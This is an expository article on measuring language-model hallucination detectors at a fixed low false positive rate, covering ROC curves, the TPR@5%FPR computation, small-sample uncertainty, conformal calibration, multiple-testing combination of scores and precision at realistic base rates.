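# Detecting language model hallucinations at a fixed low false positive rate

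## What a hallucination detector does and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a large body of writing about which pieces tend to follow which. Its answers to factual questions are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a fluent answer a hallucination when it is false, or when nothing in the model's training data or the prompt supports it. A hallucination detector is a procedure that classifies a model's answer as factual or hallucinated without access to the correct answer. A detector can err by missing a hallucination or by flagging a factual answer. One way to compare detectors is by the share of hallucinations each catches while flagging at most 5 percent of factual answers.

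### How a model arrives at a confident false answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then it outputs one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two sentence openings. After "Lionel Messi is a", the token "footballer" may get a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, because Messi probably appeared often in the training text. After "John Smith is a", the probability may be spread thinly over many professions,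 but the model still outputs one of them.

A model can easily answer the birthday question with a correctly formatted date, because the format recurs throughout the training text. But the particular date doesn't follow from any pattern. If the training text never gave it, nothing favours one day over another. The sampling step still produces a day, and the result looks just like a date that appeared in a hundred sources.

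*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. The result holds even if the training text contains no errors. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. For example, if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

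Later stages of training could teach a model to reply "I don't know" instead. But they argue that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Their example is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

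The wording of an answer also gives little sign that it is wrong, so a detector has to work from something other than tone. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3 percent had no hedge such as "I think" or "might". They did not count "likely" as a hedge, so some of those answers were softer than the figure suggests.

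### Two meanings of "hallucinated"

A hallucination can mean a wrong answer or an unsupported one, and an unsupported answer may happen to be right. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, but note that many people define it as output that isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. For example, a model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 tries. That correct guess counts as a hallucination only if the label depends on support rather than correctness.

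*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. The paper calls a claim a "confabulation" if it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The G12C answer is also arbitrary, but it isn't a confabulation because it is correct. The paper distinguishes confabulations from false answers that a model gives consistently because it was trained on a common misconception.

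This affects the scoring of detectors directly. Take a detector that repeats the question and flags answers that vary. It will tend to flag the correct Sotorasib answer and pass the misconception. Under a correctness label those are two mistakes, and under a support label neither is. So a study's results depend on its labelling rule, and studies do differ:

- *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) treats incorrectness as the most basic condition, whether the standard is a source text, the facts of the world or an instruction.
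- Manakul and colleagues had people grade 1,908 sentences that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. The graders marked 761 as majorly inaccurate, 631 as having minor inaccuracies and 516 as accurate. Both grades of inaccuracy counted as non-factual in the main test.
- *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) contains a narrower rule. A claim that the reference answer explicitly contradicts is a hallucination, but an answer that is wrong and merely vague is generally just incorrect.
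- Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, use both readings in one paper. On SimpleQA they label an answer hallucinated if it disagrees with the correct one. In their synthetic experiment they train a model on invented biographies, then ask for the birthplaces of people who were never in the training data, and any birthplace the model gives for such a person counts as hallucinated. Those people do not exist, so there is no true birthplace for the answer to hit or miss.

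### From an answer to a flag

A detector computes a single number, the detection score, from the question and the model's answer. If the score is above a threshold that the detector's operator set beforehand, the detector flags the answer as hallucinated. Otherwise, the answer passes. For example, the detector in *LLM-Check*, by Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, runs the prompt and response through a language model, derives a score from the model's internal computations, and compares that score with a threshold.

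The score needs no meaning of its own. Nearly all the variants of SelfCheckGPT give scores from 0, for a sentence grounded in valid information, to 1, for a hallucinated one, but a score of 0.7 there is no promise of a 70 percent chance of hallucination. Other detectors produce numbers with no fixed range. What matters is only that hallucinated answers tend to score higher than factual ones. (Some quantities run the other way, such as the probability that the model gave to its own words. Reversing the sign fixes that.)

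A detector's score depends on how much of the model its operator can access. Manakul and colleagues call a detector black-box if it has only the text of the answers. Such a detector can still repeat a question and compare the answers, and three different birthdays for one man would strongly suggest a hallucination. A grey-box detector also uses the probabilities of the output tokens, so it can measure how flat the distribution is after "John Smith is a". A white-box detector uses the internal activations, the values that each layer of the network computes on the way to the next token. One example is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to separate factual from hallucinated answers.

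Researchers often don't get to make this choice, because many models are available only through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, Wang and colleagues could use only the confidence that the models reported in words and the agreement between repeated answers. Sadi and colleagues used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but still got no probabilities because their cloud service returned the probability fields empty on every call.

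Sriramanan and colleagues use "black-box" differently, to mean that the model that wrote the answer is inaccessible. Their method then feeds the finished answer to a substitute such as Llama-2 and computes the score from the substitute's activations. A detector that is black-box in their sense may therefore still rely heavily on activations.

### Four outcomes and four ratios

To measure a detector, researchers collect answers, label each one as factual or hallucinated, and compare the labels with the flags. The detector itself gets no access to the labels during the test. Suppose that a model has answered 200 questions, that 40 of the answers are hallucinated, and that a detector with a fixed threshold flags 32 answers in all (the numbers are invented):

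| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinated | 24 (true positives) | 16 (false negatives) | 40 |
| Factual | 8 (false positives) | 152 (true negatives) | 160 |
| Total | 32 | 168 | 200 |

Here, "positive" means flagged as hallucinated, because the detector's purpose is to find hallucinations. Some results treat accurate text as the positive class instead. Manakul and colleagues report results both for finding inaccurate sentences and for finding accurate ones, so it is worth checking which class a published figure refers to.

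Four ratios come out of the table.

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags: 24 of 40, or 60 percent.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of factual answers that the detector flags: 8 of 160, or 5 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged answers that are in fact hallucinated: 24 of 32, or 75 percent.
- The base rate is the share of all answers that are hallucinated: 40 of 200, or 20 percent.

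The FPR is the easiest of these to misread. An FPR of 5 percent means that the detector flags 5 percent of the outputs that are not hallucinations, not that 5 percent of its flags are false. In the table, 8 of the 32 flags are false, or 25 percent, so precision is 75 percent.

TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, so neither changes with the mix of hallucinated and factual answers, as long as the new answers of each kind resemble the old ones. Precision uses a number from each row, so it depends on the mix. With 1,600 factual answers instead of 160, a detector with the same FPR would produce 80 false positives and the same 24 true positives, and precision would drop from 75 to about 23 percent.

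The base rate is a property of the collection of answers, not of the detector, and in a test set it often depends on how researchers built the set. About 73 percent of the sentences that Manakul and colleagues collected were inaccurate. One of Wang and colleagues' test sets combines 2,000 people from the training data with 2,000 who do not appear in it, which fixes the base rate at one half.

### Moving the threshold

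These counts all depend on the threshold. A lower threshold flags more answers, both hallucinated and not. Each threshold gives one pair of FPR and TPR, called an operating point, and a detector has one operating point for each way a threshold can divide its scores.

A detector has scored ten answers, five hallucinated and five factual. From highest to lowest, the scores are 0.97 (hallucinated), 0.91 (hallucinated), 0.84 (factual), 0.76 (hallucinated), 0.65 (hallucinated), 0.52 (factual), 0.41 (factual), 0.33 (hallucinated), 0.20 (factual) and 0.08 (factual). These ten answers are enough to show the shape of a graph with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis.

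With the threshold at 0.99, the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero and the curve starts in the bottom left corner. As the threshold drops, each hallucinated answer it passes raises the TPR by 20 percentage points and moves the curve up, while each factual answer raises the FPR by 20 points and moves the curve right. The top two answers are hallucinated, so the TPR reaches 40 percent while the FPR is still zero. The factual answer at 0.84 then raises the FPR to 20 percent. The next two answers are hallucinated and raise the TPR to 80 percent, the two after that are factual and raise the FPR to 60 percent, and the hallucinated answer at 0.33 raises the TPR to 100 percent. The last two answers are factual and move the curve along the top edge to the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

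This staircase is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change it.

The area under the curve (AUROC) summarizes the whole staircase in one number. In the example, each step to the right is 0.2 wide, and the heights of the curve at the five steps are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.80. Each step stands for one factual answer, and the height there is the share of hallucinated answers that score above it. The area is the average of these heights, so it is also the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen factual one. In the example, the hallucinated answer scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs. (A tied pair counts as half.) A detector that assigns scores at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every hallucinated answer above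 every factual one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold because the area covers all thresholds.

TPR at 5 percent FPR, written in papers as TPR@5%FPR, is the highest TPR on the same curve at an FPR of 5 percent or less. In the table of 200 answers, the detector flags 8 of 160 factual answers, which is an FPR of exactly 5 percent. The value is therefore 60 percent, unless another threshold catches more hallucinations without flagging a ninth factual answer. With only ten answers, flagging one factual answer puts the FPR at 20 percent, so the threshold can go no lower than 0.84 and the value is 40 percent.

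## How TPR at 5 percent FPR is computed, and how far the number can be trusted

TPR at 5 percent FPR can be computed without the whole ROC curve. The factual answers alone determine the threshold, and the TPR is the fraction of hallucinated answers that score above it. However, some published values are based on very few answers, and they often use a threshold that an operator could not have known in advance.

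### The algorithm

Take n factual answers and m hallucinated ones, all with scores.

1. Sort the factual scores from highest to lowest.
2. Work out k, the number of false positives allowed, which is 5 percent of n rounded down.
3. Set the threshold equal to the factual score in place k + 1. At most k factual answers score above it.
4. Count the hallucinated answers that score above the threshold, and divide by m.

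Any lower threshold would flag at least k + 1 of the factual answers, which is more than 5 percent. So no permitted threshold gives a higher TPR than this one.

Here are invented scores for 20 factual and 20 hallucinated answers:

- Factual: 0.91, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.61, 0.57, 0.52, 0.48, 0.45, 0.41, 0.37, 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, 0.22, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04
- Hallucinated: 0.97, 0.94, 0.88, 0.85, 0.83, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.69, 0.64, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.46, 0.43, 0.35, 0.28, 0.24, 0.17, 0.09

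Five percent of the 20 factual answers is one answer, so the threshold is the second-highest factual score, 0.78. One factual answer scores above it. Six of the 20 hallucinated answers also score above it, from 0.79 to 0.97, so TPR at 5 percent FPR is 30 percent.

This result depends heavily on the two highest factual scores, while the other eighteen don't affect it as long as they stay at or below 0.78. If the answer at 0.78 had scored 0.86, the threshold would be 0.86, only three hallucinated answers would exceed it, and the TPR would drop to 15 percent.

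A detector that assigns scores at random flags factual and hallucinated answers equally often, so its TPR at 5 percent FPR is about 5 percent. This is the chance level for judging a published value, whereas the chance level for AUROC is 50 percent. In small tests the chance level is higher than 5 percent. The n factual scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and a hallucinated answer's random score is equally likely to land in any of them. Since k + 1 of the gaps lie above the threshold, the exact chance level is (k + 1)/(n + 1), which is 9.5 percent for the 20 factual answers above and 5.05 percent for 2,000.

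### Ties and yes/no detectors

The algorithm works well when all the scores differ, but many detectors produce only a few distinct scores. Suppose a detector samples ten more answers to a question and counts how many disagree with the original, so it has only 11 possible scores. Among factual answers, 3 percent score 10 and another 6 percent score 9. Among hallucinated answers, 20 percent score 10 and another 30 percent score 9. Flagging only the 10s gives an FPR of 3 percent and a TPR of 20 percent. Flagging the 9s as well raises the FPR to 9 percent and the TPR to 50 percent. No threshold gives an FPR between 3 and 9 percent, so the TPR at 5 percent FPR is 20 percent.

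Some software draws a straight line between the two operating points and reports the TPR at exactly 5 percent FPR, which here is 30 percent. No threshold achieves that pair of rates. A detector could reach it on average by flagging a random third of the answers that score 9, but few operators would want to flag answers at random. Wang and colleagues define their measure as the TPR when the FPR is "at most 5%", which fits the stricter reading.

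Ties can also push the value to zero. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2026), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, report what looks like a real case. One of the scores they test is lexical similarity, which compares the wording of repeated answers to the same question. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, with answers from Mistral-7B, it has an AUROC of 85.57 percent, yet its TPR at 10 percent FPR is 0.00. With Llama-2-13B the TPR averages 30 percent, but its standard deviation over ten repeats of the experiment is 20 points, while that of the AUROC is less than one. A block of tied scores at the top, containing about a tenth of the factual questions, would explain both results. If the block is slightly too big, no threshold qualifies except one that flags nothing. If it is slightly smaller, the detector can flag the whole block. (This is an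 inference from the figures.)

A detector that only answers yes or no has one operating point besides flagging everything and flagging nothing. If its FPR at that point is above 5 percent, the only permitted choice is to flag nothing. Sriramanan and colleagues report a dash instead of a TPR for three such detectors in their main comparison, which uses FAVA-Annotation. FAVA-Annotation is a set of model-written passages in which people marked the errors, and a passage counts as hallucinated if it contains any hallucination.

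The other columns show that two of the three detectors with dashes had only one operating point. When a detector has one operating point and is tested on equal numbers of factual and hallucinated answers, AUROC and accuracy both equal (1 + TPR − FPR)/2. Both are 50.30 percent for Self-Prompt, which asks a model whether the response is true, and both are 53.29 percent for a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to mark errors. They differ for the prompt variant of SelfCheckGPT (50.08 and 54.19 percent), so it had more than one threshold. That detector converts several yes/no verdicts to zeros and ones and combines them, so tied scores may explain its dash.

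### How many answers stand behind a percentage

A table of TPRs can show how many hallucinated answers were in the test. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Sriramanan and colleagues published, except where they state the count.

The TPRs reported for FAVA-Annotation are all multiples of 1/167. For example, 13.17 percent is 22/167 and 1.80 percent is 3/167. The evaluation used equal numbers of passages with and without hallucinations, so there were 167 of each and 334 in total. The reported accuracies also fit this total (67.96 percent is 227/334). Five percent of 167 is 8.35, so each detector could make at most 8 false positives.

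They also used RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported parts of model-written texts. The test used news summaries and counted a summary as hallucinated if any part was marked. The only TPRs reported for GPT-4's summaries are 0.00, 3.70 and 7.41 percent, which are zero, one and two out of 27. Llama-2-7B also scored summaries by three other models, and the TPRs for those fit 145, 101 and 193 hallucinated summaries. The total for all four models is then 466. One detector catches 39 of these, which gives exactly the published average of 8.37 percent.

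Sriramanan and colleagues give the number of passages for each type of error in FAVA-Annotation. The false relations group has 50 passages, 25 with hallucinations and 25 without, and its TPRs are 0, 4 and 8 percent. Each detected hallucination adds 4 percentage points to the TPR, so no detector could have scored 5 or 6 percent.

The table shows how much some of these values could vary by chance. It gives 95 percent confidence intervals calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small counts. Each interval contains, roughly, the true rates compatible with the observed count.

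| Result from Sriramanan and colleagues | Published TPR | Hallucinations caught | 95 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention score with Vicuna-7B, FAVA-Annotation | 24.55 percent | 41 of 167 | 19 to 32 percent |
| Attention score with Llama-2-7B, FAVA-Annotation | 14.97 percent | 25 of 167 | 10 to 21 percent |
| Classifier on layer 30 of Llama-2-7B, FAVA-Annotation | 1.79 percent | 1 of 56 | 0.3 to 9 percent |
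| Hidden score with Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth, GPT-4 summaries | 3.70 percent | 1 of 27 | 1 to 18 percent |

(The attention and hidden scores are both numbers computed from a model's internal activity.)

INSIDE, a competing detector, scores 13.17 percent, which differs from 14.97 percent by only three passages, far too few to rank the two. The interval around the classifier's 1.79 percent includes 5 percent, the rate expected by chance, so the classifier may be uninformative at this threshold rather than worse than chance. For the GPT-4 summaries, readers can't tell from the column whether a detector is useless or catches a sixth of all hallucinations.

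With the 2,000 answers per class in Wang and colleagues' synthetic tests, each detected hallucination adds 0.05 percentage points to the TPR, and a TPR of 15 percent would have an interval of about 13.5 to 16.6 percent. A test of that size is large enough for most questions about one trained model, but it doesn't measure how much the result would change if the model were retrained from a different random start.

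### The threshold is an estimate too

The intervals in the table are too narrow because they don't include the uncertainty in the threshold. On FAVA-Annotation, the threshold is the ninth-highest score among 167 factual passages, and a different set of 167 would have given a different threshold.

The size of this error doesn't depend on the detector if no scores are tied. When the threshold is the (k + 1)th highest of n factual scores, the share of all factual answers above it, which is the actual false positive rate, follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. For 167 passages, the average is 5.4 percent and the middle 95 percent of the distribution runs from about 2.5 to 9 percent. For 27 factual summaries, that range is about 1 to 19 percent, and for 2,000 answers it is about 4 to 6 percent.

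An error in the threshold changes the TPR more where the ROC curve is steeper. Suppose the TPR rises two points for each point of FPR near the threshold. With 167 passages per class, uncertainty in the threshold then adds a standard deviation of about 3.5 points to a TPR near 15 percent, on top of 2.8 points from the sample of hallucinated passages. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which gives 4.4 points. The interval around 14.97 percent would widen from 10–21 to roughly 6–24 percent. With 2,000 answers per class and the same slope, the interval would extend about 2.5 points either way.

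With the raw scores, the bootstrap can estimate an interval without assuming a slope. Each round draws n factual and m hallucinated scores from the originals, with repeats allowed, and runs the whole algorithm on them, including the choice of threshold. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the resulting TPRs is an interval that accounts for both errors. This interval is less reliable when k is 1 or 2, because it then depends on a couple of extreme scores that the bootstrap can only repeat.

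### A threshold for answers nobody has labelled

The algorithm uses the labels of the test answers to find the threshold. An operator can't do this, because new answers arrive without labels. In the preprint of *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) set the threshold for each single score on the factual test questions, and they describe the result as the maximum that the score can achieve.

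Other choices can inflate a detector's results in the same way. Sriramanan and colleagues report the attention score from layer 21 of Llama-2 in one test and from layer 5 in another, and note that its performance can vary a lot between layers. If they picked these layers using results on the test passages, the published values are somewhat too high. Wang and colleagues say they chose their linear probe's layer by its performance on the training set, which avoids the problem.

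Operators usually calibrate the threshold using the scores of answers that are known to be factual and kept out of the test set. This doesn't require hallucinated examples, because the FPR depends only on factual answers.

One way to calibrate is with a conformal p-value. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the classical formula:

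p = (1 + c) / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of calibration answers, and c is how many of them score at least as high as the new answer. A small p means that few factual answers score this high. To keep the FPR at 5 percent, the detector flags the new answer when p is at most 0.05. For example, if 30 of 999 calibration answers score at least as high as the new answer, p is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.031, and the detector flags the new answer.

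If the new answer is factual and comes from the same source as the n calibration answers, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance that it ranks in the top 5 percent is therefore at most 5 percent. The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the new answer itself.

That 1 makes the rule slightly stricter than the algorithm for test data. If the 20 invented factual answers were a calibration set, p would be at most 0.05 only for a new answer that scores higher than all of them, so the threshold would be 0.91 instead of 0.78. With fewer than 19 calibration answers, the smallest possible p exceeds 0.05, so the detector would never flag an answer.

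Magesh and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, not for the particular set the operator has. With 1,000 calibration answers, the true FPR of the resulting threshold usually lies between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent, and in almost half of all draws it is above 5 percent. Because the operator keeps using the same threshold, the error doesn't average out over time. A related problem is that p-values from the same calibration set depend on each other, which invalidates some standard ways of combining them, such as Fisher's test. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) addresses this with more cautious p-values that hold for the given calibration set with high probability.

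Neither version helps if the new answers differ from the calibration answers. Suppose an operator calibrates on easy trivia and then uses the detector on medical questions. If the model's correct medical answers vary more in wording, they may get higher scores than correct trivia answers, and many more than 5 percent of them could be flagged. Detectors do have trouble with new kinds of data, as later evidence will show. The TPR isn't guaranteed either. Magesh and colleagues point out that guaranteeing it would require knowing in advance what the unusual cases look like.

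### Combining several scores under one limit

Different scores fail on different models and questions, and an operator may not know beforehand which one to trust. Li and colleagues therefore adapt a method that Magesh and colleagues developed for out-of-distribution detection, the task of noticing when a model's output can't be trusted because the case is unlike its training data. The method combines several scores while keeping a limit on the FPR. (Both papers call the FPR the "false alarm rate" and the TPR the "detection power".)

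Adding up the scores works better than testing them separately when an unusual input raises all of them, but worse when it raises some and lowers others. Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with two independent scores that follow a standard normal distribution for ordinary inputs. If unusual inputs raise one score by 1 and lower the other by 1, the sum has the same distribution as before, so at an FPR of 5 percent it catches only 5 percent of them. Testing the scores separately, with a correction for having two tests, catches at least 17 percent. If unusual inputs instead raise both scores by 1, the sum catches about 41 percent and separate tests catch about 32 percent (these percentages are calculated from their formulas).

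For hallucinations, the procedure works as follows.

1. The model answers the question 20 times. From these answers, the detector computes K scores, which measure in different ways how much the answers disagree.
2. It converts each score to a conformal p-value, using a calibration set of questions that the model reliably answers correctly.
3. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest.
4. It compares the j-th smallest with a limit of (α/H) × (j/K), where α is the desired FPR and H is (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K).
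5. If any p-value is at or below its limit, it flags the question.

The scores may depend on each other because they all come from the same 20 answers, and the sum of fractions in H corrects for any form of dependence. The number ε is a safety margin for the error in the calibration set.

With five scores, a desired FPR of 10 percent and no safety margin, the limits are about 0.9, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5 and 4.4 percent. A question might have p-values of 1.2, 1.5, 4, 20 and 60 percent. The smallest is above its limit of 0.9 percent, but the second smallest is below its limit of 1.8 percent, so the detector flags the question, although neither score would be enough alone.

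The guarantee is stronger than the one for an ordinary conformal p-value. If the calibration set is big enough, with probability 1 − δ the FPR is at most α for the particular set the operator has. The required size depends only on α, δ, ε and K, so an operator can calculate it without knowing anything about the model. However, the guarantee makes the limits much stricter. For five scores, 1,000 calibration questions, an FPR of 10 percent and δ of 5 percent, the paper's condition requires an ε of about 3.2 (again worked out from the formula). This divides every limit by more than four, so the smallest p-value would have to be around 0.2 percent instead of 0.9.

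Li and colleagues used 1,000 calibration questions by default, but without such a margin. They write in the preprint that this number is too small for a strong guarantee, and that they chose the factor α/H "empirically" so that the FPR came out at 10 percent. The TPRs in the preprint show how well the combination separates the two classes at that FPR, but an operator who fixed the limits in advance and relied on the theorem could get different results.

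The labelling rule also differs from those in the tests above, because the method classifies questions rather than single answers. An answer counts as correct if its Rouge-L similarity to the reference answer, a measure of shared word sequences, is above 0.3. A question counts as non-hallucinated if at least 18 of its 20 answers are correct, so a question the model answers correctly 17 times counts as hallucinated. Sriramanan and colleagues object to Rouge-L in general, because adding several false words to an answer may barely change its similarity to the reference.

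These are some of the TPRs at 10 percent FPR from the 2026 paper. At 5 percent they could only be equal or lower.

| Questions | Model | Worst single score | Best single score | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval (general questions) | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 69.4 | 74.9 |
| CoQA (conversations about a text) | Llama-3.1-8B | 37.1 | 72.1 | 74.2 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.3 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
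| CoQA | Qwen3-4B | 1.4 | 58.1 | 40.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.8 | 63.9 | 44.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.2 | 32.7 | 18.2 |

(For HaluEval, 16 correct answers out of 20 were enough, and for GSM8K, 14.)

The combination has the highest TPR on HaluEval, CoQA and TriviaQA for all four models in the main comparison, but its lead over the best single score ranges from 0.01 to 5.6 points. In the preprint, which combined fewer scores, it didn't have the highest TPR on CoQA for any of the four models. Its main advantage is over the worst single score, which matters because someone choosing a single score can't know beforehand which will be best.

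This argument holds less well for the last three rows. Long answers and worked solutions differ in wording and intermediate steps even when correct, so several scores become nearly useless or worse. A useless score can still produce a small p-value by accident, so the limits for all the other scores have to be stricter. With Qwen3-4B, lexical similarity alone would have done much better than the combination, but the combination still catches 40.7 percent, compared with 4.7 percent for a simple average of the scores.

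Lexical similarity has an advantage in these tests because it and the labelling rule both measure shared wording. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels from a language model that judged whether each answer was consistent with the reference. On CoQA with Llama-2-13B, the AUROC of lexical similarity fell from 88.4 to 73.5 percent, while that of the combination rose from 90.9 to 91.9 percent.

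They also tested calibration on a mix of 3,000 questions from CoQA and TriviaQA. The TPR on each set changed by less than two points, which they interpret as a sign that mixing does little harm. But the results compare TPRs at an FPR of 10 percent, so they don't show how far the FPR would drift if the limits stayed fixed while the questions changed. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes that new factual questions produce scores with the same distribution as the calibration questions.

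## Why the false positive rate is held low

When most of a model's answers are factual, even a small false positive rate (FPR) can produce more false flags than true ones. This is the main reason to compare detectors at a low FPR. How much a low FPR matters depends on how often the model hallucinates and how harmful each kind of error is.

### From two rates to precision

With a base rate of π, the detector correctly flags a share π·TPR of all answers and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)·FPR. This gives a formula for precision:

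precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Sriramanan and colleagues measured a TPR of about 15 percent at 5 percent FPR for the attention score with Llama-2. On a balanced test set of 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 factual answers, a detector with these rates flags 150 hallucinated answers and 50 factual ones, so its precision is 75 percent. If only 5 percent of the 2,000 answers are hallucinated, it flags 15 of the 100 hallucinated answers and 95 of the 1,900 factual ones, and its precision drops to about 14 percent.

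A much better detector, with a TPR of 75 percent, would flag 75 hallucinated answers and the same 95 factual ones, for a precision of about 44 percent. Even if a detector caught all 100 hallucinations, almost half of its flags would be wrong.

The ratio of correct to false flags shows why:

correct flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

The ratio of hallucinated to correct outputs is 1 on a balanced test set and 1/19 at a base rate of 5 percent. At that base rate, the TPR has to be 19 times the FPR before half of the flags are correct. Halving the FPR raises precision exactly as much as doubling the TPR, but the TPR can't go above 100 percent, while the FPR can keep falling.

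### How often current models hallucinate

Published rates for recent models run from about 1 to 60 percent, depending on the task.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models almost 40,000 programming prompts each and checked their responses for software packages that don't exist. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages mentioned were invented, and 2.2 to 3.4 percent of responses contained at least one invented package. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.

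The rate also varied by programming language within a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro invented a package in 5.9 percent of its Python responses and 1.1 percent of its JavaScript responses. A detector with a TPR of 75 percent and an FPR of 5 percent in both languages would have a precision of 48 percent for Python and 14 percent for JavaScript.

Harder questions produce much higher hallucination rates. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held conversations with models about law, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Outside the coding tasks, they asked for citations and counted a claim as hallucinated if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a rate of about 30 percent with web search and 60 percent without. They cite a rate of around 1 percent for the GPT-5 models on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long answers about well-documented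 topics.

The table gives the precision of three detectors at 5 percent FPR over this range.

| Base rate | TPR 15 percent | TPR 75 percent | TPR 100 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| 3 percent | 8 | 32 | 38 |
| 5 percent | 14 | 44 | 51 |
| 30 percent | 56 | 87 | 90 |
| 60 percent | 82 | 96 | 97 |

The case for a very low false positive rate is strong for routine questions but weak for questions like those in HalluHard, where even the first detector is right more than half the time.

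### A test at a natural base rate

Most test sets are balanced or nearly balanced. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also includes a test in which errors are as rare as they are in practice. It uses peer reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference. People wrote these reviews, so the errors are human, but a hallucination is defined in the usual way, as a claim that the paper contradicts or doesn't support. For example, one reviewer asked why the threshold was 0.5, when the paper gave it as 0.2.

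Two experts checked 1,161 reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20, a base rate of 1.7 percent. Lin and colleagues then ran six detectors on the same reviews. Some were language models given only a prompt, and others were fine-tuned on another conference's reviews, into which a language model had inserted errors. The precisions below are calculated from the published counts.

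| Detector | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | FPR | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 0.3 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 | 22.1 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 | 23.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 33.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 34.0 | 3.5 |

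The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B caught every hallucination and left 272 reviews to check, of which 252 were fine. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 20 reviews, and 17 of those flags were correct. (With 20 hallucinations in the sample, the difference between 17 and 20 catches could be chance. The difference between 3 and 252 false alarms could not.)

On NeurIPS reviews with inserted errors, a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on the same data had a precision of 87 percent and a TPR of 85 percent. If the test was balanced, with errors in half of the reviews, its FPR was about 13 percent. With the same TPR and FPR, a base rate of 1.7 percent would reduce precision to about 10 percent. The rarity of real errors therefore explains nearly all of the drop in precision from 87 to 7.4 percent, and the higher FPR on real reviews explains the rest.

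Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 of the cases it flagged. Of these, 11 (5.5 percent) were genuine hallucinations. Some of the false alarms came from reviewers who had quoted exaggerated claims from the papers they were reviewing.

### What the errors cost

A false alarm most obviously wastes the time someone spends checking a correct answer. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates extract and check the claims in ten answers about research papers, the work took around ten hours, because they had to read the papers first. At an hour per answer, the first detector's 95 false alarms in 2,000 answers would take 95 hours to check, and the detector would catch 15 hallucinations.

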